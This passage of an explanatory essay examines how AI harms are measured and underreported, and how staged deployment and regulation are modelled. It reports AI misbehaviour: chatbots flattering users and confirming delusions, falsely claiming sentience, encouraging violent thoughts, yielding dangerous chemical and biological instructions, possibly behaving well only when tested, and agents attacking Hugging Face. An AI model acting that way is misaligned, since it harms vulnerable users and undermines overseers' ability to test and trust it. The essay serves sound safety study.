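For many kinds of data, the highest scores rise in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

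Suppose that the most dangerous request in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has one in 10,000. The probability rises from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrinks by a third. If the straight-line trend holds, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests. The most dangerous request in 10,000 would then succeed about once in 460 attempts, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about once in 60. A developer who tested 1,000 requests once each would probably have seen nothing wrong.

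The researchers tested the method on Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 models, using requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72 percent were. The average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts were far off. A simpler method, which assumed the scores followed a bell curve, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the extreme-value method. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake for a developer about to release a model.

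An estimate that is off by a factor of ten would be useless for pricing insurance, but it may be good enough for deciding whether a behavior will appear once a week or once a century. The method can also estimate the chance of at least one harmful answer across all requests, which may be high even when no single request is likely to produce one. If a million requests each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent.

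The largest forecasts in the study covered 500,000 requests, while popular chatbots receive billions. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to hold at that scale, but they could not check this. The models they tested are also long out of date. More importantly, the method assumes that the test requests resemble those the model will receive after release. Attackers change their approach when one fails, and ordinary users find new uses that the test did not include.

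An outside observer could apply the method by sampling a model's answers many times, though this is expensive. Only the developer knows what users ask, so the outsider would have to guess at a representative set of requests. The method also requires that a program be able to recognize a harmful answer, for example by a telltale ingredient, and many harms from everyday use can't be recognized this way.

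## Harms that leave no report

If a hospital checks 300 of a chatbot's answers and finds none dangerous, it has some evidence that the chatbot is safe, because its staff looked for danger in all 300. An outside observer who has heard of no harm has much weaker evidence, because the chatbot may have harmed people who never told anyone.

### When silence is evidence of safety

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a chatbot is harmful. A harmful chatbot would have harmed 320 people by now, while a safe one would have harmed nobody, leaving nothing to report. The observer searches the news, incident databases and forums and finds no reports.

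The value of this silence depends on the reporting probability *r*, the chance that a harm gets through all six filters into a public record. If *r* is the same for each of *n* harms, and one report doesn't make another more likely, the chance that a harmful chatbot has led to no reports is

(1 − *r*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*rn*)

Here *rn* is the number of reports the observer should expect from a harmful chatbot. If 1 harm in 64 gets reported, that number is 320/64 = 5, and the chance of no reports is only about 0.65 percent. The observer's belief that the chatbot is harmful becomes

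(0.2 × 0.0065) / (0.2 × 0.0065 + 0.8) ≈ 0.002

or 0.2 percent. If only 1 harm in 6,400 gets reported, the same silence leaves the belief at 19 percent.

| Reporting probability | Expected reports if harmful | Chance of no reports if harmful | Belief in harm after no reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 64 | 5 | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 640 | 0.5 | 61% | 13% |
| 1 in 6,400 | 0.05 | 95% | 19% |

A lack of reports is therefore good evidence of safety once a harmful system would have produced about three or more. Fatal crashes of self-driving taxis meet this condition quickly because nearly all become public, but liver injuries from a chatbot's advice may never meet it.

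Observers seldom know how likely a harm is to be reported. Suppose probabilities of 1 in 64 and 1 in 6,400 seem equally plausible. An absence of reports then lowers the estimated probability that the harm is occurring from 20 to about 11 percent, and nearly all of that 11 percent comes from the possibility that the harm occurs but people almost never report it. Another month without reports would change the estimate little. The observer would learn more by checking how often such harms get reported, for example by taking cases from hospital files and counting how many appear in a public database.

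### Slow and thinly spread harms

Some harms are unlikely to be reported because they build up slowly. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, by Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), describes a 14-year-old who died by suicide after a relationship of several months with a chatbot persona on Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. Such a relationship can end badly without any single message breaking a safety rule, so someone who checked the messages one at a time might find nothing to report. This case became public after the boy's death, but a teenager who withdrew from his friends for several months and then recovered would probably not appear in any database.

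Jiao and colleagues collected 1,331 public incidents involving children, most from the OECD monitor. Sexualization was the most common type of harm to individual children, with 316 incidents, while addiction or compulsive use had 79. The researchers warn that this ranking reflects what is publicly reported. It does not show that sexualization outweighs slower harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, which rarely produce an event anyone could report.

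The list of possible harms also included children's desensitization, lost productivity and the erosion of trust in public information. No incident received any of these labels, perhaps partly because each incident could have only one label for harm to individuals and one for harm to society. The absence of these labels is not evidence of safety, because harms like these rarely happen on a particular day.

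Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, acknowledge the same limitation in their 499 incidents. Their two source databases define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC also requires it to be sudden. A loss of critical thinking across a society would take months or years to measure, so it would hardly qualify. A harm that the definition excludes has zero probability of being reported, so a lack of reports is not evidence that the harm is absent.

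Harm can also be spread so thinly that no victim has much reason to complain. Li and colleagues describe magazines that received floods of poor AI-generated submissions. If 500 submissions each waste five minutes of an editor's time, the magazine loses about 42 hours. The public heard about this because the loss fell on a few editors, some of whom closed their online submission portals. If 2,500 people had each lost one minute, the total would have been the same, but probably nobody would have mentioned it. Li and colleagues added a category for this harm because the earlier lists they reviewed did not cover it.

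### Harms to third parties and harms nobody traces

The person harmed by an AI system may never have used it. In 2023, students at a secondary school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nude images. The girls had no account with the app, so they could not rate it or complain as customers. The students who used it may have been satisfied, and a developer who relied on customer feedback would have learned nothing about the harm.

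Still, some harm to third parties is recorded. Most of the incidents that Li and colleagues studied harmed people who had not used the system, and malicious use was the most common cause. (An earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found that most harmed the user.) A fake image is itself evidence, and in Almendralejo the images circulated in messaging groups. A job applicant has no such evidence if a recruiter's chatbot rates her lower because of her name, a risk that Stein and Dunlop mention.

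People often notice a harm but do not connect it with AI. Li and colleagues note that people may hide their use of AI at work or in academic settings, so harms from it seldom get reported. Invented legal citations have become public many times, partly because judges and opposing lawyers look citations up. An invented figure in an internal report may never be checked, and anyone who does find it may blame the employee who wrote the report.

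People may also fail to recognize what a chatbot is doing to them. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 185 accounts of mental harm sent to the Human Line Project, a support group. Users wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote 90. Social isolation appeared in about 31 percent of the users' own accounts and 84 percent of those written by other people. Loss of insight, meaning that the person no longer recognized that something was wrong, appeared in 22 percent of the users' accounts and 60 percent of the others.

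The two groups described different people, and relatives may have written mainly about the most serious cases. The form for relatives also asked directly whether the person had become isolated, which could explain part of the first gap. But as Morrin and colleagues note, loss of insight would itself make a user less likely to report it. A system that relies on users to report problems will therefore miss many of the people worst affected by delusions.

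A harm may stay in confidential files even when the patient connects it with a chatbot. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) mentions a review by Olsen and others of psychiatrists' case notes. The review found 38 patients who had indicated that a chatbot may have played a harmful role in their mental health. Incident databases that rely on news articles could not have found these patients unless they or their families had gone public.

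### Harms the user enjoys

Users have little reason to complain about a chatbot that flatters them. This became a problem for OpenAI in April 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On April 24 the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

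OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During training, the company scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited sycophancy.

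Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. The tests that could block a release on safety grounds mostly concerned malicious users. In a small trial, real users seemed to like the new version, but some of the company's expert testers said that its behavior "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call". Willison (2025), commenting on OpenAI's account, thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the user trial over the testers.

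A larger trial would not have helped, because more data reduces random error, and the error here was in what the trial measured. Suppose users like 80 percent of the ordinary model's answers and 84 percent of the flattering model's. With 1,000 ratings of each, the difference is barely distinguishable from chance. Collecting 100,000 of each would make it unmistakable, and the company would become more confident in the wrong choice.

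Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found a similar problem with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for conversations that could lead users to believe false things, hand over moral judgments to the chatbot, or let it make personal decisions for them. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for these harms had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. The figures cover only people who chose to give a rating, usually before they could know how the advice would turn out. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, but others with similar regrets may never have returned to say so.

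### Millions of distressed users and a handful of cases

Developers can sometimes estimate what incident databases miss. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the share of users and messages that showed certain signs of distress. The table converts the shares of users into numbers of people, using the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had around then.

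| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

By contrast, Mengesha and colleagues found only six individual American cases linked to suicide or self-harm in the AI Incident Database for 2025, and three in the OECD monitor. The accounts that Morrin and colleagues analyzed mention four suicides and five cases of harm to others, although nobody verified them.

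The two figures measure different things, so dividing one by the other does not show that the databases miss nearly every case. OpenAI counted people who showed signs of distress, whatever the cause and however well ChatGPT responded. Many of them would have been just as distressed without a chatbot, and some may have felt better after using it. The databases contain cases in which somebody alleged that a chatbot had contributed to the harm.

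OpenAI's figures cover one week worldwide, while the database searches covered one year in the United States. Multiplying the weekly figures by 52 would count many people repeatedly. Adding the three rows would also overcount people, because some users show more than one sign.

Measurement error also matters when the signs are this rare. If OpenAI's detection method wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, those errors alone would amount to 0.1 percent of users, two-thirds of the figure for suicidal planning. OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives and that small differences in method can change the results considerably.

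Mengesha's estimate that chatbots mishandled about 4 million American conversations about self-harm in 2025 is probably too high. The researchers estimated that users showed suicidal intent or planning in about 12 million conversations, then applied the failure rates from OpenAI's tests, including 60 percent for the first seven months of the year. But OpenAI deliberately filled those tests with difficult conversations and says the error rates do not represent ordinary use. If chatbots had failed in 3 percent of the 12 million conversations, the total would be 360,000.

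The comparison still suggests that the databases are incomplete. If ChatGPT had seriously harmed one in 10,000 of the 1.2 million people who showed signs of suicidal planning in a single week, that would be 120 people, far more than either database recorded for the year. But nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the true share is higher or lower, and OpenAI may not know either.

### Catastrophes that have not happened yet

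The absence of reports is also weak evidence that a system won't cause a rare catastrophe. A catastrophe would almost certainly be reported, but even a dangerous system would probably not have caused one yet. Suppose a dangerous system has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and an observer starts out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that a particular system is dangerous. A year without a catastrophe lowers that estimate to 19.7 percent. Ten such years would lower it to about 17 percent, and by then the developer would have replaced the system many times.

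A system might also behave well only when it detects a test or a monitor. This is a practical concern because leading models could tell tests from real use much better than chance in a 2025 study by Needham, Edkins and others.

### Research that does not depend on reports

Randomized trials can reveal harms even when no victim reports them, notices them or blames the chatbot. Researchers randomly assign people to use a chatbot or not, or to use different versions, and compare the groups. Morrin and colleagues cite a 2026 *Science* paper by Cheng and others, which found that sycophantic AI made people less inclined to act considerately toward others and more dependent on the AI. Trials can also find benefits. Moore and colleagues cite one in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved significantly more with a therapy chatbot than on a waiting list. That result is weak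 evidence about chatbots not designed for therapy.

Trials become very expensive when the harm is rare, because they need so many participants. Suppose 0.07 percent of people would show signs of psychosis or mania without using a chatbot, and using one doubles that share. Researchers would need about 34,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. They would also have to exclude or closely protect the most vulnerable people, who may be the ones at risk.

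Detecting slow harms requires longer studies as well as larger ones. The median length of chatbot use was 12 months in the accounts that Morrin and colleagues analyzed, so a trial of a few weeks could miss most of what happened. In a long-term panel, researchers follow the same people for years and regularly ask about their mood, friendships and chatbot use. Morrin and colleagues call for such studies because they found no surveillance data on these harms.

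A panel can show whether people became isolated before or after they began to use a chatbot heavily, which accounts written afterwards can't establish reliably. But people drop out of panels, and those in trouble may drop out first. Participants also choose how much they use chatbots, so a third factor, such as losing a job, could cause both heavy use and isolation. Updates may also change the chatbot during the study.

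Users can also give researchers their conversations. Moore and colleagues obtained 391,562 messages, some through the Human Line Project, from 19 people who had experienced psychological harm. An AI model sorted the messages, and its agreement with human readers was moderate. More than 80 percent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21 percent the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Chatbots encouraged violent thoughts in a third of the cases where users expressed them.

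Conversations like these can show how a delusion develops over thousands of messages, which no survey or incident report could. But Moore and colleagues deliberately selected people who had been harmed and left out conversations that showed no delusions, so their data cannot show how common such cases are. They also had no comparison group, so flattery might be nearly as common in conversations that end well. Donors had to give up a lot of privacy, sharing an average of about 20,000 private messages each.

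Developers have conversations from users who would never donate them. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom were at Anthropic, analyzed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, the researchers saw only AI-generated ratings and summaries of groups of similar conversations. In 0.076 percent of the conversations, or about one in 1,300, Claude's answers had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 76,000 such cases.

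The rate varies widely by subject. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software development. An outsider who judged Claude by what programmers say would therefore be relying on the users least likely to encounter these problems.

The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, because they could see only one conversation at a time and not what the user did next. They found signs that a user had actually adopted or acted on a distorted belief in 0.048 percent of conversations, which they consider a minimum. The figures could also be too high because of false positives. Over 95 percent of the AI model's ratings were within one severity level of a human's, but if it wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would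 account for two-thirds of the 0.076 percent rated severe.

Outsiders cannot repeat such a study, because they do not have the logs. For the same reason, they cannot repeat the measurements behind OpenAI's claim that its 2025 updates reduced undesirable answers in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 percent. OpenAI defined what was undesirable, measured it and published the result. Clinicians who rated a sample of answers agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

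Stein and Dunlop want regulators to require access for independent assessors and approved researchers. They point out that Britain's Office for National Statistics already receives anonymized payment data from credit card companies. But conversations about suicide or a marriage are much harder to anonymize than card payments and, as Stein and Dunlop acknowledge, a government that could read them might use them against its critics. Developers could instead run an outsider's analysis on their own servers and release only the totals, though the outsider would have to trust that the developers had run it on all the data.

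### Harms that tests did not anticipate

OpenAI draws a more hopeful lesson from the sycophantic update, arguing that real use helps it find subtle problems its tests miss. The dates support this. The company finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. OpenAI also says it had not fully recognized how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. By October it was publishing estimates of how many users showed signs of distress.

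This is a fair point, since developers can hardly test for a use they have not thought of. But the update was unusually easy to notice because it changed a familiar product for hundreds of millions of people within two days, so users could compare it with the version they had used the week before.

Sharma and colleagues found that, among Claude conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment seemed to rise from late 2024 to late 2025, especially after May. They do not know why, and different kinds of users may have begun to leave ratings. ChatGPT's users helped to expose the flattering update within a weekend, but finding this slower, apparent trend required researchers with access to Anthropic's data.

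## Whether to deploy in order to learn

OpenAI argues that real use reveals problems its tests miss. If so, people have to use a system before anyone can know how dangerous it is, and the first users take a risk that everyone else learns from. Economists have modeled how fast to adopt a technology in this situation. Their recommendations range from waiting for decades to adopting everywhere at once, mainly because the economists assume different things about how people discover harm and whether people can still reverse the adoption once they do.

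### The case for waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a planner who decides when each sector of the economy should switch from an old technology to a new one. The new technology improves faster, but it may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. Each year that passes without a disaster makes everyone think one is less likely, and they learn this no matter how many sectors use the technology. If a disaster strikes, a sector that has switched may be unable to switch back.

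For a technology that suits all sectors equally well, the planner should switch a sector when

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (D − 1) × Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

Q_N and Q_O are the sector's output with the new and the old technology, so the left side is what it gains now by switching. On the right, μ is the probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would strike, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The brackets contain what the sector would then lose, which is all the future output of the old technology plus the damage beyond what the new one produces. D is the damage as a multiple of output, ρ is the discount rate, and g_N and g_O are the two growth rates.

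Acemoglu and Lensman give an example in which there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming. If it is coming, it strikes after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors cannot switch back to the old technology, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. The discount rate is 4 percent, and the old technology grows 2 percent a year. The table shows what the rule implies for two growth rates of the new technology.

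| Years without a disaster | Probability that one is coming | Sectors that should have switched, 2.6% growth | Sectors that should have switched, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

The sectors where a disaster would do the least damage switch first, and adoption speeds up once the planner is fairly sure that the technology is safe. A faster-growing technology spreads a little sooner at first because its advantage over the old one builds up more quickly, but after 40 years it should be in far fewer sectors than a slower-growing one. Damage grows with the technology's abilities, so permanent damage amounts to 500 times the current year's damage at 3.8 percent growth, compared with 71 times at 2.6 percent. Relatively little is also lost by delaying when most of the benefit lies in the distant future.

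The result depends heavily on a growth rate close to the discount rate, which makes the distant future count for so much. The assumption that the planner learns even when no one uses the technology is harder still to accept. With 2.6 percent growth, no sector should use it for about the first 18 years, yet the planner's estimate of the chance of a disaster falls by more than half during that time. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn or might increase the risk, but they leave this for later work.

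They also find that private firms adopt the technology too early if they bear only part of the damage. One of their remedies is to bar the most dangerous sectors from using it until a set date and leave the others free to choose.

A company may have reason to wait even if it ignores harm to others. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) describes an "AI waiting paradox", in which technical progress makes AI more valuable but also strengthens the case for postponing commitments that are hard to reverse. A system built around today's models may soon be outdated. The company can run a pilot in the meantime, but this is better than waiting without one only if what it learns about its own needs is worth more than the pilot costs.

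### When people learn only from use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite about learning. His planner can discover a harm only if people use the technology, and wider use makes discovery more likely. Gans solves the two-period model for both reversible and permanent adoption.

Suppose a national health service is considering a chatbot for its hospitals and is planning two years ahead. The chatbot would save $10 million a year, but if it is dangerous it would also cause $30 million of harm a year. The service thinks there is a 40 percent chance that it is dangerous. The expected loss from a year of use is therefore $2 million (10 − 0.4 × 30 = −2).

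| Situation | Year 1 | Year 2 | Total, in $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any harm shows in year 1, and hospitals can stop | −2 | +6 | +4 |
| Any harm shows in year 1, but hospitals can't stop | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Any harm shows only after year 2 | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| The service waits while laboratory tests settle the question | 0 | +6 | +6 |

In the first row, the service stops after a year if the chatbot is dangerous. There is a 60 percent chance that the chatbot is safe and saves another $10 million, which gives the 6. In the next two rows, the chatbot has the same potential for harm, but the service learns of the harm too late to avoid any of it. If a dangerous chatbot's harm has only a chance *v* of showing in the first year, using the chatbot for both years unless harm shows gives a total of −4 + 8*v*. This is positive only if *v* is above one half, so the service should deploy the chatbot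 only if any harm is more likely than not to show in time.

More generally, if any harm shows in the first period and adoption is reversible, deployment is worthwhile when

μ < (1 + *w*)*b* / (*d* + *wb*)

where μ is the probability of harm, *b* is the benefit per period, *d* is the damage per period and *w* is the weight the planner gives to the second period. (Gans's January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoffs in the draft imply a plus.) With equal weights, the health service should accept up to a 50 percent chance that the chatbot is dangerous. If it could learn nothing from the first year, it should accept at most *b*/*d*, or 33 percent.

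The experiment is more attractive when a safe chatbot could be used for longer. If the hospitals could use one for ten years, and any harm would show in the first, the service should try it even if it were 80 percent sure that the chatbot was dangerous. But if the possible damage were $10 billion a year, the service should try it only if the chance of danger were below about 1 percent, because stopping after the first year would not undo that year's harm.

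Gans calls Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption "lab learning" because it means harms are discovered without any adoption. This favors waiting. In the last row of the table, the health service gains $2 million more by waiting for a conclusive test than by experimenting on its patients. Waiting would still be better with an imperfect test, as long as the test had more than a 75 percent chance of finding a real danger. Gans thinks such tests work well for drugs and building materials but less well where AI changes how people behave. A social media algorithm can seem harmless in a short trial and still have broad effects once everyone uses it.

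When adoption is permanent, the prospect of learning can make a partial release the best choice, even if the service would otherwise have released the chatbot to all of its hospitals or none. Suppose that the chance of discovering a harm in the first year equals the share of hospitals that use the chatbot, and that those hospitals can't stop using it. If the chance that the chatbot is dangerous is 30 percent, the service should start with 58 percent of its hospitals, whereas it would start with all of them if it expected to learn nothing. If the chance is 35 percent, it should start with 46 percent of its hospitals, whereas it would not start at all if it expected to learn nothing. If the chance is 40 percent, it should not start.

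### When the developer knows more than the regulator

The planners in these models see all the available evidence, but in practice the developer usually sees it first. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) assume that a developer learns privately as it develops a technology, and that nobody can undo the development. The regulator knows neither what the developer has learned nor how it learns. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule that gives the regulator the best guaranteed result, however the developer learns.

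The best rule is a fixed fee plus a hard limit on how far the developer may go. Up to the limit, the developer pays no further tax and can respond freely to what it learns. The regulator can safely allow this because the developer is always more willing to continue than society should be, so any news bad enough to make the developer stop would also have convinced the regulator to stop.

The hard limit guards against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Suppose the developer of the health service's chatbot has to pay for only half of the harm, or $15 million a year. It would want to continue as long as it thought the chance of danger was below 10/15, or 67 percent, while society should want to stop above 33 percent. A long period without a disaster could leave the developer's estimate between the two, so that it continues when society should want it to stop. A tax proportional to development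 is not enough in such cases, and the losses to society have no upper bound. A regulator that is also learning should move the limit, but only in response to changes in its own beliefs about safety.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning. Both the developer and the regulator can learn from a technology's use at a larger scale and from waiting, but the developer may know more, and increases in scale are permanent. Under these assumptions, the best rule is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how much the developer may scale up in each period and changes as evidence comes in. Among rules with the same guarantee, it is the only one that a regulator would never later have reason to abandon.

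The theory does not determine where the limit should be, and a regulator that fails to notice harms will set it too high. In the June 2, 2026 version of their paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo themselves wrote that more powerful AI systems "have not caused significant harm", and that the 2023 call for a pause in AI development therefore seems premature in hindsight. Less than six weeks later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. By then, people had also filed lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots.

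### Letting others go first

When several people or organizations could try a technology, each may prefer to let someone else do it. *Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) analyzes this with a "two-armed bandit", an imaginary slot machine with two levers. Several players have the same machine, and each can learn from the others' experiments. This makes information a public good, so players are tempted to use it without contributing. Unlike the hospitals in an information cascade, which saw only one another's choices, these players also see the results.

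Suppose that ten national health services are considering the same chatbot and think there is a 55 percent chance that it is dangerous. A service that tries it for a year can expect to lose $6.5 million in the first year and gain $4.5 million in the second, a total loss of $2 million, so none of them wants to go first. But if one did, the other nine could wait for the result and gain an average of $4.5 million each, or $40.5 million together. They could easily afford to compensate the first service for its expected loss. Without such an agreement, no service tries the chatbot, and none of them learns whether it is dangerous.

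Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, work out how much learning is lost this way. One of their examples is a new drug that health authorities in different places can try. If the drug is good, it produces successes at random times, and a single success proves it. If it is bad, there are none, so everyone gradually becomes more pessimistic while waiting. If the authorities cooperate, they should stop when their belief that the drug is good falls to

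*p* = *ms* / [(*m* + *N*)(*g* − *s*) + *ms*]

where *N* is the number of authorities, *s* is the value of the established drug and *g* is the average value of the new one if it is good. The last quantity, *m*, is the discount rate divided by the rate at which a good drug produces successes.

If *g* is twice *s* and *m* is 1, a single authority should stop when its belief falls to one in three, and ten that cooperate should continue until theirs falls to one in twelve. Keller and colleagues show that if the ten act separately and all behave alike, they stop at one in three, just as a single authority would. If they start with a belief of 50 percent, they will give up on a good drug half of the time, compared with one time in eleven if they cooperated.

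The players can do better by taking turns. Bolton and Harris also found an encouragement effect, in which a player experiments more now because the results may persuade others to experiment later. Keller's players lack this incentive, because a player who gets the first success has nothing left to learn from the others' experiments. In *Strategic Exploration for Innovation*, Li (2021) finds that shared knowledge can substantially reduce free-riding when it speeds up later discoveries.

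Judging an AI system's safety means waiting for failures instead of successes. *Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) studies players trying to learn a new technology's failure rate, and Bonatti and Horner study a similar game in which failures are public. AI failures often remain private, and an early adopter that hides its failures still suffers the loss, but nobody else learns from it.

Free-riding does not always lead to too little use. If each of the ten health services pays for only half of the harm, each expects to gain 10 − 0.55 × 15 = $1.75 million from using the chatbot in the first year, so all ten will adopt it at once. Society's expected loss that year is then $65 million instead of $6.5 million, although one trial would have been enough to reveal the danger. ChatGPT gained hundreds of millions of users within three years, so a shortage of willing users hardly seems to be the main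 problem for chatbots. Careful measurement is more likely to be scarce, because a hospital that checks 300 of a chatbot's answers and publishes the results pays for work that every other hospital can read for free.

### Release in stages

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that only large-scale deployment can show with confidence that a self-driving car is safe enough, but that developers can hardly justify such deployment without that confidence. The paper proposes basing the decision to deploy on a combination of testing, rigorous engineering, a good safety culture and feedback after release.

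Releasing a system in stages, which AI developers call iterative deployment, can reduce this circularity. A developer starts with a small group of users or a limited version of the system, and expands if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way in 2019, in progressively larger versions. Developers argue that they learn from small early failures how to prevent large later ones, and that society has time to adapt. Koh and Sanguanmoo report that the idea of buying time to develop safeguards is widespread among the leading AI companies, and cite the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

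The argument is convincing if each stage is small enough to limit the damage and long enough to reveal it. As Salako and Muhammad describe it, "confidence bootstrapping", a method Bishop and others developed for self-driving cars, bases the size of each stage on a lower bound on the chance that the system will get through a limited future period without failure. Deployment starts small because the bound is low at first, and it can expand as safe operation raises the bound.

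The bound comes from conservative Bayesian inference, which finds the least favorable conclusion that fits the evidence. Suppose an assessor is 90 percent confident that a system is free of a certain serious fault, and has no idea how often it would fail if it had the fault. After *n* uses without a failure, the chance that the next *m* uses will also go well is

[0.9 + 0.1(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [0.9 + 0.1(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

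where *p* is the unknown failure rate of a faulty system. If *p* were high, the fault would probably have shown by now. If it were very low, the fault would probably not show in the next stage either. The least favorable value lies in between, and the table gives the result for it.

| Size of the next stage | Highest chance of a failure during it |
|---|---|
| One-tenth of all use so far | 0.4% |
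| Equal to all use so far | 2.6% |
| Ten times all use so far | 7.3% |

In this example, the risk of the next stage depends only on its size relative to all earlier use. A developer that accepts a 2.6 percent risk at each stage can double total use each time, multiplying it about a thousandfold over ten stages. The combined risk across all stages cannot exceed 10 percent, the assessor's original doubt.

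### When the stages are too short or too different

This calculation assumes that a failure becomes visible before the next stage begins. Suppose each stage lasts a month, but a chatbot's harmful effect takes a year to show. By the time the harm from the first stage appears, the developer will have doubled total use twelve times, a 4,096-fold increase. An assessor should therefore count only uses at least a year old, which would limit total use to doubling about once a year. Few developers would accept that pace, and a competitor might expand faster.

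Early users may also differ from later ones. A developer that first offers a model to software companies will learn little about what happens when people ask for relationship advice, where potentially harmful Claude conversations were much more common. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) examines how far a self-driving car's record in one setting can support its use in another. In its numerical example, an assessor starts out 80 percent confident in the car, and 200 test scenarios without a failure in the new setting raise this to 84.4 percent. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises it only to 89.9 percent, and more scenarios from that setting would help very little.

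Staged release also does not prevent harm that occurs before the first stage. One of the models in the attack on Hugging Face had not been released, so stricter limits on customers' access would not have prevented the attack.

Whether a developer can go back to an earlier stage depends on the product. OpenAI could withdraw the update that made ChatGPT flatter users within days because the model ran on its own servers, but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of schools, which may be unable to stop students from using language models even if the models turn out to harm learning. Withdrawing a product can also hurt people, such as the Reddit users who grieved for a discontinued AI companion.

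Supporters of deployment can reply that waiting would not reveal slow harms either, because researchers cannot observe how a year with a chatbot changes people unless some people use one for a year. This is a good argument for letting some people use a system, but not for releasing it widely. A year-long study of a few thousand volunteers and a comparison group would reveal more about common slow harms than releasing the system to a hundred million users without tracking them. Everyone else would miss the system's benefits during that year, and Gans's model gives weight to that loss.

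Small trials can miss two kinds of harm. The first is rare harm, because a trial big enough to detect it is itself a large deployment. The second is harm that may not exist until a large part of society uses the technology, such as a loss of trust in public information. Cautious critics conclude that developers should expand slowly even when every stage looks safe. Supporters can answer that the second kind of harm will not appear until use is wide, however slowly developers expand, so a slow expansion mostly delays the benefits.

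Critics have the stronger argument when adoption is hard to reverse, because slower expansion at least leaves fewer people dependent on the system when the harm appears. Slower expansion also gives others time to prepare. Gans suggests storing historical records now with timestamps that nobody can alter, so that people can later recognize AI-generated forgeries. In his model with reversible adoption, such preparations reduce the need to deploy quickly in order to learn about a harm, because they reduce the damage it would do.
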